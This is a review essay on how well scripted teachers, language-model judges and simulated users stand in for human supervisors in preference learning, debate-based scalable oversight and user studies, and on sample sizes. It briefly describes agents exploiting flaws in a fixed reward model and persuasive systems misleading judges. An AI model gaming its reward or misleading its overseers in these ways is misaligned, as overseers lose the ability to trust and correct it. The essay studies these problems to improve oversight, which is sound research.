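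Raters agreed more in the last round than in the first, which fits poorly with the explanation that late clips were almost impossible to tell apart. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. They acknowledge that choosing seems to have become easier, perhaps because more pairs contained one clearly better clip.

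The two findings may both hold because people increasingly agreed about something visible that the reward doesn't measure. For example, the crowd's final "walking" agent was running, with both feet off the ground at once. A shared preference like this raises agreement among raters while moving the agent away from the behavior the reward favors.

Timing may also explain the gap, which opened only after the last round of labels. Until then, a new round every 20,000 steps had corrected the reward model on the agent's latest behaviour. The agent then trained for another 310,000 steps with a fixed reward model, which gave it time to exploit any flaw. Metcalf and colleagues believe that the crowd's reward models generalised less well to new behaviour, and such a weakness would matter most at this stage. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar danger in a test with oracle labels. When they collected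 all the labels at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

Agreement among raters was also a poor guide to which labels were useful. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement, on the 100 with the least and on random selections. Agents trained on the high-agreement pairs earned returns of 0.55, 0.56 and 1.08 for standing, walking and running, compared with 0.66, 0.87 and 1.01 for those trained on random pairs. Agents trained on the low-agreement pairs did worst on all three tasks, but removing contested labels can still discard useful information.

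A majority vote of 50 people is also weak evidence of how well one supervisor would do. If each person picks the better clip 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others, one person's label is wrong 40% of the time, but the majority's is wrong only about 8% of the time. A robot's owner has no one else to outvote their mistakes. In the first round, when kappa was about 0.1, two people often disagreed about the same pair, so even the early advantage over the oracle might disappear with a single teacher. Training agents on individual people's labels would have tested this directly, but Metcalf and colleagues didn't do that.

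### What people do that scripts leave out

Unsolved problems have no scripted teacher, so *Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how human and simulated teachers choose, and how the resulting agents behave, in a study with 18 users. With so few users, each in only one condition, ordinary differences between individuals could easily look like differences between conditions.

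Experiments in which people reward an agent as it acts show more of what scripted teachers leave out. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Participants could send a positive or negative reward at any moment by dragging the mouse, and could attach it to a particular object. The learning algorithm treated every reward as feedback on what had just happened.

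Many people used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, when there was nothing yet to praise. The algorithm treated these rewards as feedback on whatever Sophie had just done. Adding a delay to a scripted teacher cannot reproduce this, because its rewards would still be for past actions.

About 70% of the rewards were positive. Most people gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was doing the task correctly, so the praise didn't just reflect her progress. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped criticising her because she didn't visibly react.

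People also changed how they taught as they watched the agent learn. Thomaz and colleagues had expected rewards to become less frequent over the session, but they became more frequent over the first three quarters. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback was working. Rewards for particular objects became rarer. Many participants said these did not seem to work, and the algorithm did in fact ignore which object a reward was attached to.

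When an experiment compares two algorithms, the same person may give more feedback, or a different kind of feedback, to the one that responds visibly than to the one that takes longer to show any effect. A scripted teacher with fixed settings treats both algorithms the same way, so the experiment misses this difference.

It is less certain how much teachers adapt. Thomaz and colleagues relied on observation and interviews. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) ran randomised experiments in which people trained an agent to play Tetris. The researchers told one group that the agent was learning from their feedback and another that they were criticising a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well. By the researchers' standard measure, the data were more than four times as probable if the groups were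 the same as if they differed. Believing they were teaching therefore seems to have made little difference, although this experiment didn't vary what people believed about how the agent learned.

In another experiment, Knox and colleagues made some agents play worse on purpose whenever their teacher's feedback became less frequent. Across all participants, this did not significantly change how often people gave feedback, and the agents ended up playing worse than those that always chose the move they rated best. Only people who had trained their agents well gave feedback more often, a marginal result (p < 0.1), and the extra feedback did not produce better agents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an agent's behaviour can influence its teacher.

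Instructions and training can also affect the feedback people give. Knox and colleagues first told teachers to press a key when a move was good or bad, and in a later experiment told them to press it when they felt it necessary. Feedback became less frequent, though conditions were otherwise almost identical. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained some people to compare clips by the total reward in each, as most scripts do, and others to compare them by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. When the learner also assumed that people were judging by regret, labels from the regret-trained group produced near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from an untrained group. Training people to judge by total reward led to comparatively poor results.

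A scripted teacher can also be too narrow. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) trained agents to play Pac-Man with feedback from either 26 people or an oracle that knew one winning strategy. The agents taught by people did better. The researchers suggest that people let the agent explore other ways to win, whereas the oracle gave negative feedback whenever the agent departed from its strategy.

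The difference is even larger for demonstrations. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) trained the same robot policy separately on demonstrations from a scripted controller and from people, with the same number of episodes and the same training budget for each. The researchers kept only the scripted demonstrations that completed the task, but the policy still succeeded 56.7% of the time after training on them, compared with 97.7% after training on human demonstrations. Whether a demonstration completes the task is therefore a poor guide to how much a robot will learn from it.

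The script moved differently from people, often at its maximum speed, so the researchers limited its speed and rotation to human levels. On one set of tasks, this raised the success rate from 55.3% to 60.2%, closing only about a ninth of the gap with the 97.8% rate for human demonstrations.

Similar average performance is weak evidence that a script resembles a person. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds random noise to its simulated demonstrations. On a driving task, these earned an average reward of 13.1, compared with 12.3 for human demonstrations. The paper still calls testing with real human data essential, because simulated demonstrations may never capture the kinds of mistakes people make.

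### Whether methods keep their ranking

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and to ablate them, which means removing their parts one at a time to see how much each contributes. They add that conclusions drawn from synthetic labels probably also hold for people up to the final round of feedback but may not afterwards.

The practical case for this conclusion is strong, since researchers can't recruit 50 people per pair for every small change to an algorithm. But developing a method means choosing between versions of it, and Metcalf and colleagues tested only one preference-learning algorithm. They found that its scores were similar with scripted and human teachers for part of training. They did not test whether a version that does better with scripted labels would also do better with human ones.

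*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) includes a small test of rankings. Its method, DPPO, trains a policy from preferences without first building a reward model. The paper compares DPPO with two versions of an existing method, which share a reward model but train the policy with different algorithms, IQL and CQL. With human labels on six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, the IQL version 67.8 and the CQL version 62.2.

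With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL version did much worse. The averages kept the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Because of this interaction between label source and algorithm, someone who had seen only the scripted results would have thought the CQL version far less suitable for human teachers than it was. The IQL and CQL versions share a reward model, so the difference must involve how the policy-training algorithm uses the learned rewards, which no measure of label accuracy would reveal.

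The direction of the result is also surprising, because the scripted teacher made no mistakes by its own standard. However, that standard was not quite the same as the people's, who had followed instructions about desirable behaviour, such as keeping the robot balanced, while the script only added up rewards. An and colleagues conclude that human and scripted preferences should not be treated as interchangeable.

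In a larger study of imitation learning, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues examined methods that train an agent until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from a demonstrator's. They varied more than 50 design choices and trained over 500,000 agents, using both artificial and human demonstrations. They found that artificial demonstrations were a poor proxy for human ones, and warned that evaluating algorithms only on artificial demonstrations may lead researchers to choose algorithms that perform poorly with people. Rankings of preference-learning methods may hold up better when people replace scripted teachers, but that would need its own evidence.

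On one walking dataset, VOTP's score fell by 17.3 points when human labels replaced scripted ones. With scripted labels, VOTP and three rival methods had scored between 103.2 and 109.7, so the drop was more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four. Luu and colleagues did not run the rivals with human labels on this dataset, so nobody can tell from their results which method would do best there with a human teacher.

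## Language models standing in for human supervisors

Some of a supervisor's tasks, such as judging an argument or explaining what a website should do, can't be done by a fixed rule. For these, researchers often have a large language model play the human. It may judge a stronger model's work, or follow a prompt that tells it to behave like a non-expert. In a related approach that doesn't need a language model, researchers train a network on the feedback a particular person has already given, so that it can keep giving feedback when the person stops.

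### Weak models as judges

Many experiments with model judges concern debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less picks one. The usual baseline is consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question the model. That answer is wrong half the time.

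Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used both people and language models as judges. The judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the arguing models could read. Those models could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotes were genuine. The judges' accuracy was as follows:

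| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The three conditions ranked in the same order for people and the model, and debate added 28 points to unaided accuracy for both. But consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 10 points with people and 22 with the model, so using only the model's results would have overstated the lead by more than a factor of two.

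Khan and colleagues conclude that debate is robust to variation in judge skill. Accuracy with debate was 12 points lower when a language model judged than when people did, compared with a 24-point drop for consultancy. Both kinds of judge scored higher with debate than unaided. But a trained and selected group of people differs from a language model in much more than skill, so this is weak evidence about how well debate would work with less skilled people.

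In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of human judges to save money and time. This let them cover nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with four judge models of different strengths and about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote the arguments that the judges assessed. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, though Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant often argues for the wrong answer.

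Whether debate beat letting the judge answer alone depended on the judge. On text tasks where the judge had all the information the debaters had, Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse with a debate than without one. GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Khan and colleagues' comparison gave no reason to expect that debate would fail to help some judges. These results don't show whether weaker and stronger human judges would follow the same pattern.

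A follow-up, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and gave the same claims to model judges. Half of the people were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%, but the model and the person gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Those figures imply that more than half of the model's mistakes were on claims the person had judged correctly.

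Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o each participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew this persona too, the model's accuracy after a debate rose to 78.5%, but it agreed with the people it was imitating only 66.1% of the time, no more than before. They take the higher accuracy as a sign that such models could supervise other AI systems. That may be so, but a more accurate model can still be a worse substitute for people. Adding the persona widened the gap between the model's accuracy and theirs from 0.3 points to more than 8.

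*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used newer models and no human judges. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking after the critic responded.

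Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds, though, the value of debate depends on how often the judge checks a claim instead of taking the critic's word for it. Researchers would have to measure this in people, since how often a model checks claims is weak evidence of how often people do.

Model judges can also match people's rankings while using the scale differently. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), some models agreed with human annotators on debate speech scores about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, yet strong models tended to give lower scores. This matters if a speech must reach a fixed score to pass, but not if the scores are only used to choose the better of two speeches.

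### A model told to be a non-expert

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help people without software training specify a website. The system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions, asks the user to select or rank options at each one, and writes a requirements document. Testing it required users who knew what they wanted but could not have written the document themselves.

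The researchers built these simulated users from 37 real websites. For each site, a language model wrote a detailed requirements document, which represented what the user really wanted. The researchers then generated a vague opening request that a non-expert might make, such as wanting to build a recipe-sharing platform. They gave the document, the request and a description of a non-expert to DeepSeek-R1, which answered the system's questions and could also reply "DontCare" or "DontKnow".

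Another model scored the finished document by the share of the original requirements it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the documents, the system scored 0.554, compared with 0.359 after an ordinary conversation with the simulated user. This 54% improvement was the largest in the study. But Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, scored 0.464 from the opening request alone, and the system's improvement over that score was only 19%.

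Zhou and colleagues checked the simulated user on 272 unfinished dialogues by giving human annotators the requirements document and asking them to supply the next answer. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's answers matched theirs 67.7% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Zhou and colleagues scored the model against the answers on which the annotators agreed. Those were probably the clearer cases, and the model still missed about a third of them.

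The check also could not show whether the model was ignorant in the way a non-expert is. The annotators and the model could both see the whole requirements document, whereas someone who wants a website may never have thought about much of what it contains. DeepSeek-R1 had to pretend not to understand things its prompt spelled out. Claude and GPT-5 failed even to play a non-expert who says "DontCare" or "DontKnow".

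These flaws matter more when the simulated user also provides the training signal. Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve the system's questions, with a penalty each time the simulated user replied "DontCare". The simulated user for this stage was a smaller model fine-tuned for the role, which agreed with annotators 70.7% of the time. If it wrongly replies "DontCare", the system will learn to avoid questions that real users would want to answer. Zhou and colleagues also tried the untrained system on ten cases with one human participant, a hired non-expert, and scores again rose as the interaction went on.

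### A network trained on one person's feedback

A prompted model draws on what it has learned about people in general. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) instead trained a neural network to imitate each individual supervisor. Each of the 50 participants watched an agent learn simple games, such as finding treasure in a maze, and rated it continuously for ten minutes by moving a mouse over a rating window. Meanwhile, the network learned to predict the person's ratings from the state of the game and the agent's action. The researchers kept one run in five out of training to guard against overfitting. After ten minutes the person stopped, and the network rated the agent for another ten.

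With this method, researchers don't have to guess what mistakes people make. If a participant is too lenient, the network learns to be lenient in the same situations. It keeps consistent biases like this one but loses some of the random inconsistency, because it gives only one rating for each combination of state and action.

The method assumes that a person's rating depends only on what the agent is doing at that moment. This assumption fails for someone who raises their standards as the agent improves, as one of Huang and colleagues' participants did. The researchers also assumed a fixed reaction time for everyone, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in the other games, based on preliminary trials on themselves.

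The network replaces the person as the agent starts to behave in ways the person never rated, so its ratings are extrapolations. Metcalf and colleagues' crowd-trained agents fell behind at a similar stage, after the last labels had arrived. Zhang and colleagues report success rates up to 30% higher than those of the same learning algorithm without human feedback, but this result reflects the whole procedure. They checked the network itself by inspecting its predictions on new runs. A stronger test would be to have some participants keep rating for the second ten minutes, then compare their agents with those the network had rated.

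### Simulated users and real ones

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested simulated users on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent helps a simulated customer with tasks such as exchanging a keyboard. The customer doesn't judge or train the agent, so the results are only indirectly relevant to supervision, through differences in how people and models communicate and follow instructions.

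The agent was always GPT-4o, but its success rate on the benchmark's 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed the simulated customer between two tests could therefore mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

The comparison with people used 18 of these tasks. Seshadri and colleagues ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, which gave it a simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They chose three tasks at each of these six levels. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four tasks each. The calibration error is the weighted average gap between success with people and success in simulation:

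E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is its rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. E is zero only if the two rates match at every level.

For US participants, E was 15.1 percentage points, although the average success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% in simulation. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. These errors go in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the average.

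| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, all | 45.2% | 15.1 |
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialect groups was statistically significant, and it grew with age, reaching almost 19 points among people aged 55 and over. Success did not differ significantly between countries.

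The simulated customers used polite phrases in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often. Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations from each group and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend too much effort fixing the agent's own errors and too little helping it cope with customers who misunderstand or skip an instruction.

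Changing the prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the simulated customer to be less polite cut the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and city from the participants' country cut the error by 7.9 points for participants in India but raised it by 8.6 for those in Kenya.

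Part of the calibration error probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, which would put the task at the 0% level. The agent would often do better if the researchers ran the task again with the same simulated customer. Some gap at the extremes would therefore appear even if the simulation were perfect, and the researchers could measure it with a second set of simulated runs. Task selection is unlikely to explain the difference between the dialect groups, because they faced the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated rates.

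How closely a simulation matches people also depends on how detailed the comparison is. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a language model repeat the tasks as each person's "digital twin". The twins' decisions about whether to buy matched people's well, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

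Reliance studies come closer to supervision, because participants decide whether they would trust an AI system's answer. In Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginnings of answers to questions on five subjects, with wording that ranged from certain to unsure, and chose either to rely on each answer or to look it up themselves. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same questions to language models and compared the results with the 15 published reliance rates, one for each combination of subject and level of certainty.

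The main test measured the probability that each model gave to relying on the answer. Mistral Small came closest to people but was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, whereas a second group of 50 people would be expected to differ from the first by about 2.5 points.

A stand-in whose overall reliance rate is wrong could still be useful if it reproduced the differences between conditions. But assuming no difference between subjects was more accurate than using Mistral Small, the best of these models. Across all pairs of subjects, Mistral Small's average error was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for assuming no difference and an expected 3.5 for a second human sample. It came closer on mathematics and law. When the answer sounded certain, people relied on it 90.1% of the time in mathematics and 83.3% in law, a difference of 6.8 points. Mistral Small's rates were far lower, 43.2% and 33.4%,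 but its difference of 9.8 points was only 3 points off.

A high correlation could hide this failure. Qwen 72B ranked the 15 conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, largely because both relied less on answers that sounded unsure. But when a legal answer sounded certain, people relied on it 83.3% of the time and Qwen 72B only 1.8%. Adding varied personas didn't solve the problem. In a separate test that asked models for a single decision, personas cut the error in Phi 3.5 mini's overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

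Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models might do better. They also had to reconstruct which wording went with which question, because the original study published only averages. Even so, comparing the models with a second human sample is a better standard than expecting zero error, which no group of people would achieve.

### Why a weak model is not a weak human

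A small model standing in for a poorly informed person can match the person's average score without having the same knowledge. Language models learn from text about almost every subject, so a small model may recall obscure facts and still fail at reasoning that most people find easy. Khan and colleagues avoided some of this mismatch by hiding the story from both human and model judges. Even without help, though, people scored 12 points higher than the model, so judges with the same information can still differ in how well they use it.

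Like a script, a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so it never gets tired or learns to distrust a debater who keeps bluffing. A prompt could tell the model to act tired, but the study would then test the prompt writer's idea of fatigue rather than real fatigue. Studies with stand-ins are therefore a poor guide to methods that require a person to supervise for long hours, such as approving a coding agent's commands all day.

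People and models also respond differently to persuasion. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who had started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. A model judge without a persona agreed with the human judge 52.2% of the time after consultancy, little better than chance, compared with 67.9% after a debate. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a gap in accuracy between people and the model twice as large under consultancy as under debate. In both studies, the model resembled people least when a single adviser might be misleading the judge. This is a serious limitation, because a main purpose of scalable oversight is to protect supervisors from persuasive systems that are wrong.

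Human and model judges may also make mistakes for different reasons. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier work in which many human judges erred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that model judges had strong biases toward longer arguments and toward debaters in a particular position in the transcript. To counter these biases, they showed each debate twice with the order swapped and limited the number of words. These precautions make the model's judgments fairer, but do not necessarily make them more like a human's.

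A stand-in's most misleading errors are the ones it shares with the system it supervises. Suppose a system gets 20% of its answers wrong, and the stand-in is 80% accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the stand-in's errors are unrelated to the system's, it accepts wrong answers on 4% of the questions. If it makes the same mistakes as the system, it could accept wrong answers on all 20% and still be 80% accurate. An experiment with this second stand-in would underestimate how many errors an independent human could catch.

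Such overlap is plausible because the same models, or closely related ones, often fill several roles. In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairs, the judge and the model it judged came from the same developer. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's debating lower than its abilities would suggest, and speculated that the judges favoured their own model family. In Zhou and colleagues' study, language models wrote the target documents and the scoring criteria, played the user and graded most of the results. If these models all tend to produce the same features when describing a website, the system will seem good at discovering what users want.

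### What stand-ins make possible

The main argument for using language models as stand-ins is that many of these experiments would not happen without them. Khan and colleagues' human study took more than a thousand hours of the judges' time and covered one kind of task, while Kenton and colleagues' study with model judges covered nine.

Repetition is also much easier. A researcher can show a model the same debate with the speakers in the opposite order, without the first reading affecting the second. Several models can also judge identical transcripts, so that differences in their verdicts come from the judges alone. But exact repetition isn't always possible. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but its developer had retired it. Wang and Hu found that changing the batch size could shift Qwen 7B's probability of relying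 on an answer by up to 21.5 points for the same prompt, although its average rates moved by less than 2 points.

Researchers can choose the stand-in's quality, which is its most useful feature for claims about robustness. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the same debates and found that the strongest judge was the most accurate whichever model was debating. Replacing one model with another is a crude way to vary quality, because it changes the judge's knowledge, reasoning and biases together. Withholding a document from the judge or corrupting a chosen share of its verdicts changes less at once.

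Varying the judge can also reveal problems worth testing on people. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge did worse after a debate than when it answered alone, which suggests that a judge may need a certain level of skill before debate helps. An experiment that recruited only capable human judges could not have found this.

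## Who is recruited and how many

When researchers test a method on people instead of stand-ins, their choice of participants limits what the results can show. A method that works for ten robotics students may handle the differences among them well, but those students cover only a narrow range of supervisor quality.

### Where participants come from

Authors and their lab colleagues are the easiest people to recruit because they cost nothing and already understand the interface. But they also know how the algorithm learns, so they can avoid feedback that would hinder it, and they want it to succeed. They are unlikely to make the mistakes of someone who doesn't know how the system uses feedback.

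Campus posters mostly attract young people who are at ease with technology. In *Meet My Sidekick!* (2026), an experiment on how people respond to a robot, the 36 participants whose data the researchers kept averaged 22.7 years old, and all rated their experience with computers at 7 out of 7. For *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), Hou and Eiben recruited 18 people by campus poster to steer a simulated agent with a joystick. All had some experience of machine learning, and seven had a lot. We can learn little from either sample about how a retired person would teach a household robot.

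Crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk give researchers access to large pools of people who do small online tasks for pay. But researchers cannot see who is at the keyboard, and a worker on a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly. In some fields, most participants come from these platforms or from universities. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews 53 studies of trust in robots and other artificial agents. Of these, 22 recruited through universities or schools and 15 through online platforms.

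Freelancers can work for weeks, which gives researchers time to train them. However, studies usually include few of them, and a freelancer who hopes for another contract may learn to give the answers the client seems to want. Domain professionals, such as doctors or programmers, have the knowledge some supervisory jobs require, but they are expensive and busy, and may never have supervised an AI system.

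Readers often can't tell what participants knew. Of the 121 user studies covered by *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), only 57 reported participants' knowledge of the subject and only 34 their knowledge of AI. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Those papers often reported how researchers recruited labellers, but frequently left out the labellers' training, pay, language skills and demographics.

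### How many take part

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, examined 45 preference learning studies from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. Only 22 of the studies had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those 22, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about participants' demographics. Eighteen reported a sample size, ranging from 4 to 143 with a median of 19, and six of these had ten participants or fewer.

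Robotics experiments are similarly small. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 papers in which real people gave feedback to a robot. It lists ten as pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants and only five as large-scale. It adds that the larger samples did not represent the robots' intended users.

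Samples are smaller still in research where people guide an agent as it acts. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GUIDE, observe that most earlier studies of this kind had fewer than ten participants, mostly fewer than five, and that the participants often included the designers.

By contrast, 31 of the 53 trust studies had at least 100 participants. Much of the difference is probably because a questionnaire can take minutes, while teaching an agent can take an hour or more and requires a separate training run for each person. Habit may also contribute. *Have I Got the Power?* found that most papers at recent human-robot interaction conferences did not report calculating how many participants they needed.

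### GUIDE's 50 participants

Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the games, and paid them $20 a session. Before the training began, the researchers measured abilities that might affect how well participants trained an agent. Participants lined up a ball with a target by eye, clicked when the screen changed colour and predicted where a moving ball would go. They also solved two kinds of puzzle about the shapes of objects and tried to recognise a maze from a video of an agent moving through it.

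The 15 people with the highest scores trained better agents than the group as a whole. The two shape puzzles, in which participants mentally rotated pieces or fitted them together, best predicted overall success. Participants with faster reactions tended to train better agents in hide-and-seek, the game in which late feedback was most likely to be applied to the wrong action.

The strength of these relationships is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for the overall link between test ranking and agent performance, but the correlation coefficient they print is above 7, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also compared six tests with three games and a total score, which makes 24 correlations. About one of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

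Zhang and colleagues also claim that GUIDE is robust to individual differences. They counted how many participants had trained an agent that reached each of a series of target scores. In the two maze games, more people reached the targets with GUIDE than with an improved version of Deep TAMER, an earlier method. But this would also happen if GUIDE added ten points to everyone's result, leaving the gap between the best and worst trainers unchanged. The 15 top scorers got better results, which suggests that the trainer's ability still mattered. The evidence therefore supports a claim that GUIDE performs better across many people, but not that it performs equally well whoever the trainer is.

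### Why more labels cannot replace more people

Small studies can produce large datasets because each participant may label hundreds of clips. But someone who misunderstands the task will carry that misunderstanding from clip to clip. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two labels from the same person are than two from different people. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike, and if ρ is 1 and each label is either right or wrong, each person gets every label right or every label wrong.

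Suppose n people give m labels each, and a single label has variance σ². To find the variance of one person's average, add the m variances and the m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and divide by m²:

Var(one person's average) = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Averaging over n people divides this by n. The result is larger than the variance for nm independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

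D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of labels by D gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative about the average. With 5 people, 200 labels each and ρ = 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 labels carry the information of about 48 independent ones. Spreading the same 1,000 labels over more people helps a great deal:

| People | Labels each | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
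|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 20.9 | 48 |
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

Asking the same five people for more labels would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed n/ρ, which is 50 here.

If people are right 75% of the time on average, a correlation of 0.1 means that their individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 labels as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the average accuracy, when the correct figure is 6.3.

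Two hundred labels from one person can still teach a robot a lot about what that person wants, but a claim about supervisors in general rests on only five people. The claim may also fail for uncommon kinds of supervisor, which an average can hide. If one person in ten has a habit that makes the method fail, a random sample of five will include nobody with that habit 59% of the time. That chance falls to 14% for a sample of 19, the median in Muslimani and Taylor's count, and to 0.5% for a sample of 50.

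Some researchers clearly distinguish the number of people from the number of observations. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a plan for 50 students to review four manuscripts each, and describes the resulting 200 reports as "not 200 independent samples". In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), five operators each remotely controlled a robot in conversations with five different users, and each user had one conversation under each of three conditions. The 75 conversations involved 25 users but only five operators, so they are a weak basis for claims about how operators differ.

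### Why more seeds cannot replace more people

Repeating training runs with different random seeds can also make a study look larger than it is. A seed sets the chance elements of a run, such as the network's starting weights, so the repetitions show how much luck affects the result when the teacher stays the same. This is useful for comparing how well algorithms learn from a given teacher. For example, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) ran 30 repetitions with a scripted teacher in *DQN-TAMER* because the performance of such algorithms can vary widely between seeds.

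*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces R4, a method that learns from ratings of single clips. Eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated robot tasks. The researchers trained five reward models for each participant, which gave 35 runs from seven people on one task and 30 runs from six people on the other. R4 learned significantly faster than an earlier method and earned higher returns. It performed only slightly worse with human ratings than with scripted ones, and the researchers conclude that it is robust to variable human feedback.

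The participants did vary, using anywhere from 4 to 12 rating levels. But the five runs for each person shared the same ratings, so they say nothing about how a ninth person would rate. Suppose final scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between people and another 10 between seeds. With seven people and five seeds each, the standard error of the average score is

√(100/7 + 100/35) ≈ 4.1 points

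Even unlimited seeds would only reduce it to 3.8, whereas 35 people with one seed each would bring it down to 2.4.

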